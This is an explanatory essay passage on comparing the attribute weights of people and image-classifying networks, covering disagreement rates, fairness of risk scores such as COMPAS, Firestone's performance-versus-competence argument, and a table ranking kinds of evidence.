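Mismatches still matter because the weights predict where the person and the network will disagree, which the overall agreement rate does not. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, they agree on 91% of animals. If head and outline are both above average, both scores are too, and the same holds below average, so the two can disagree only when one attribute is above average and the other below. That happens for about 14% of the animals, and the person and the network disagree on 61% of those.

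The weights also help predict what happens when the data change. If the same person and network classified animals from a collection in which head and outline were unrelated, they would disagree on 34% of them instead of 9%. This is the strongest argument for comparing weights, because nobody could have predicted this increase from accuracy on the original collection. The same thing happened to the digit network that relied on the coloured square.

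Still, a mismatch predicts only that the network and people will disagree, and the network may be right when they do. If many animals in the new collection had their heads turned away, relying on the outline could work better.

Weights also matter when people have to justify a decision or want to contest it. A defendant with a high risk score may want to know whether her race affected it. Telling her that a different formula, which ignores race, would have given her the same score wouldn't answer her question. Fisher and colleagues note that opaque models can leave people rated high risk with no explanation or recourse. They also point out that the line between acceptable and unacceptable attributes is often unclear. Prior convictions may help predict reoffending, but they can also stand in for race if the police arrest some groups more often than others for the same behaviour.

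Redundancy makes this argument stronger. The range for race and sex in the COMPAS analysis starts at 1.00, so some model can reproduce the scores nearly as well without relying on either. When such alternatives exist, a developer cannot defend an objectionable weight by claiming that accuracy requires it. But the standard here is whether a weight is acceptable, and a weight can match people's weights without being acceptable, as when a model copies the weights of biased judges.

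### Performance and competence

A real mismatch can still be weak evidence of what a model is capable of. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they did not expect them to fall. Yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they do expect things to fall but have poor control of their hands.

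Firestone argues that researchers should remove such constraints before treating a difference between people and machines as a deep one. He describes three ways to do this:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it while people notice nothing. When researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to turn "cat" into "dog" also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
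- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. They have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, people picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict.
- **Give each a suitable version of the task.** People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

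The patch experiment bears most directly on attribute weights. People and networks needed different patches, so they presumably relied on different features, but their accuracy fell in the same way. Firestone considers the difference in features less significant than the similarity in how recognition works, which would make a mismatch in weights fairly superficial. Whether that view is right depends on the purpose of the comparison. A psychologist looking for a model of human vision may care more about the process, while a dermatologist needs to know whether a classifier is responding to the lighting.

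Many comparisons of weights fall short of these principles. In the mammal study, for example, people and the network did different tasks, which could account for part of the mismatch. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Comparing a network's revealed weights with people's stated weights risks this, because people may be describing how they think they ought to classify.

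The case for hidden competence is less convincing when it depends on retraining. Many networks classify a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant as an elephant. After training on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the class, they classified it as a cat. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along, but that their training had never required it. The comparison with babies is imperfect because psychologists found a better test of what babies already knew, whereas retraining changed what the networks could do. The experiment shows that networks of that design can learn to use shape, but it doesn't show that the original ones already could.

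Mahner and colleagues provide better evidence, because they did not retrain their network. They found that it had dimensions for round, boxy and tube-shaped objects, and suggest that networks represent basic shapes even if their classifications do not reveal it. But a network can represent an attribute without using it to classify. If a network could recognise horses by their heads but relies on their outlines, it will still make the errors that this reliance causes.

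*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* also questions the evidence that people and networks respond alike under the same constraints. It reanalyses Zhou and Firestone's data with a different statistical approach. Agreement between people and networks remained above chance, but that is weak evidence that human intuition is a reliable guide to a network's errors.

Some differences between people and models remain even when the test is fair. Firestone cites an experiment in which nine image networks learned to judge whether two shapes were touching, but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Neither poor visual acuity nor a limited choice of labels could explain the gap. These networks predate 2020, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it illustrates a difference that attribute weights would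 miss. Suppose each of two shapes is equally likely to be round or square. Knowing only whether one of them is round doesn't help predict whether they are the same. The roundness of each shape therefore has an average weight of zero both for a person who always answers correctly and for a network that guesses, so their weights would match perfectly.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The table runs from the weakest evidence of a difference in reasoning to the strongest.

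| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A network's gradients rank the attributes differently from a survey of people | The two measurements disagree | Whether either describes the weights in use |
| The gradient ranking is also stable across training runs, layers and sets of pictures | The disagreement is not an accident of one measurement | Whether the network uses the attributes in that order, and whether people do |
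| The same procedure, applied to the same items, gives the network and people different weights | They probably have different priorities on those items | Whether the difference affects many decisions, and whether the procedures differ |
| The human weight also lies outside the range found among accurate models | Redundant attributes alone are unlikely to explain the gap | Whether people are less accurate, use unlisted attributes or follow a rule outside the class of models |
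| Removing one attribute changes the network's answers but not people's | The network depends on that attribute for those items, and people can do without it | Whether people also use the attribute but have a substitute for it |
| When researchers set attributes against each other, people follow one and the network follows another, across several training runs and under comparable constraints | Different attributes decide their answers, and they will probably disagree on similar items | Who is right, whether other training would change the network, and whether the two combine attributes in the same way |
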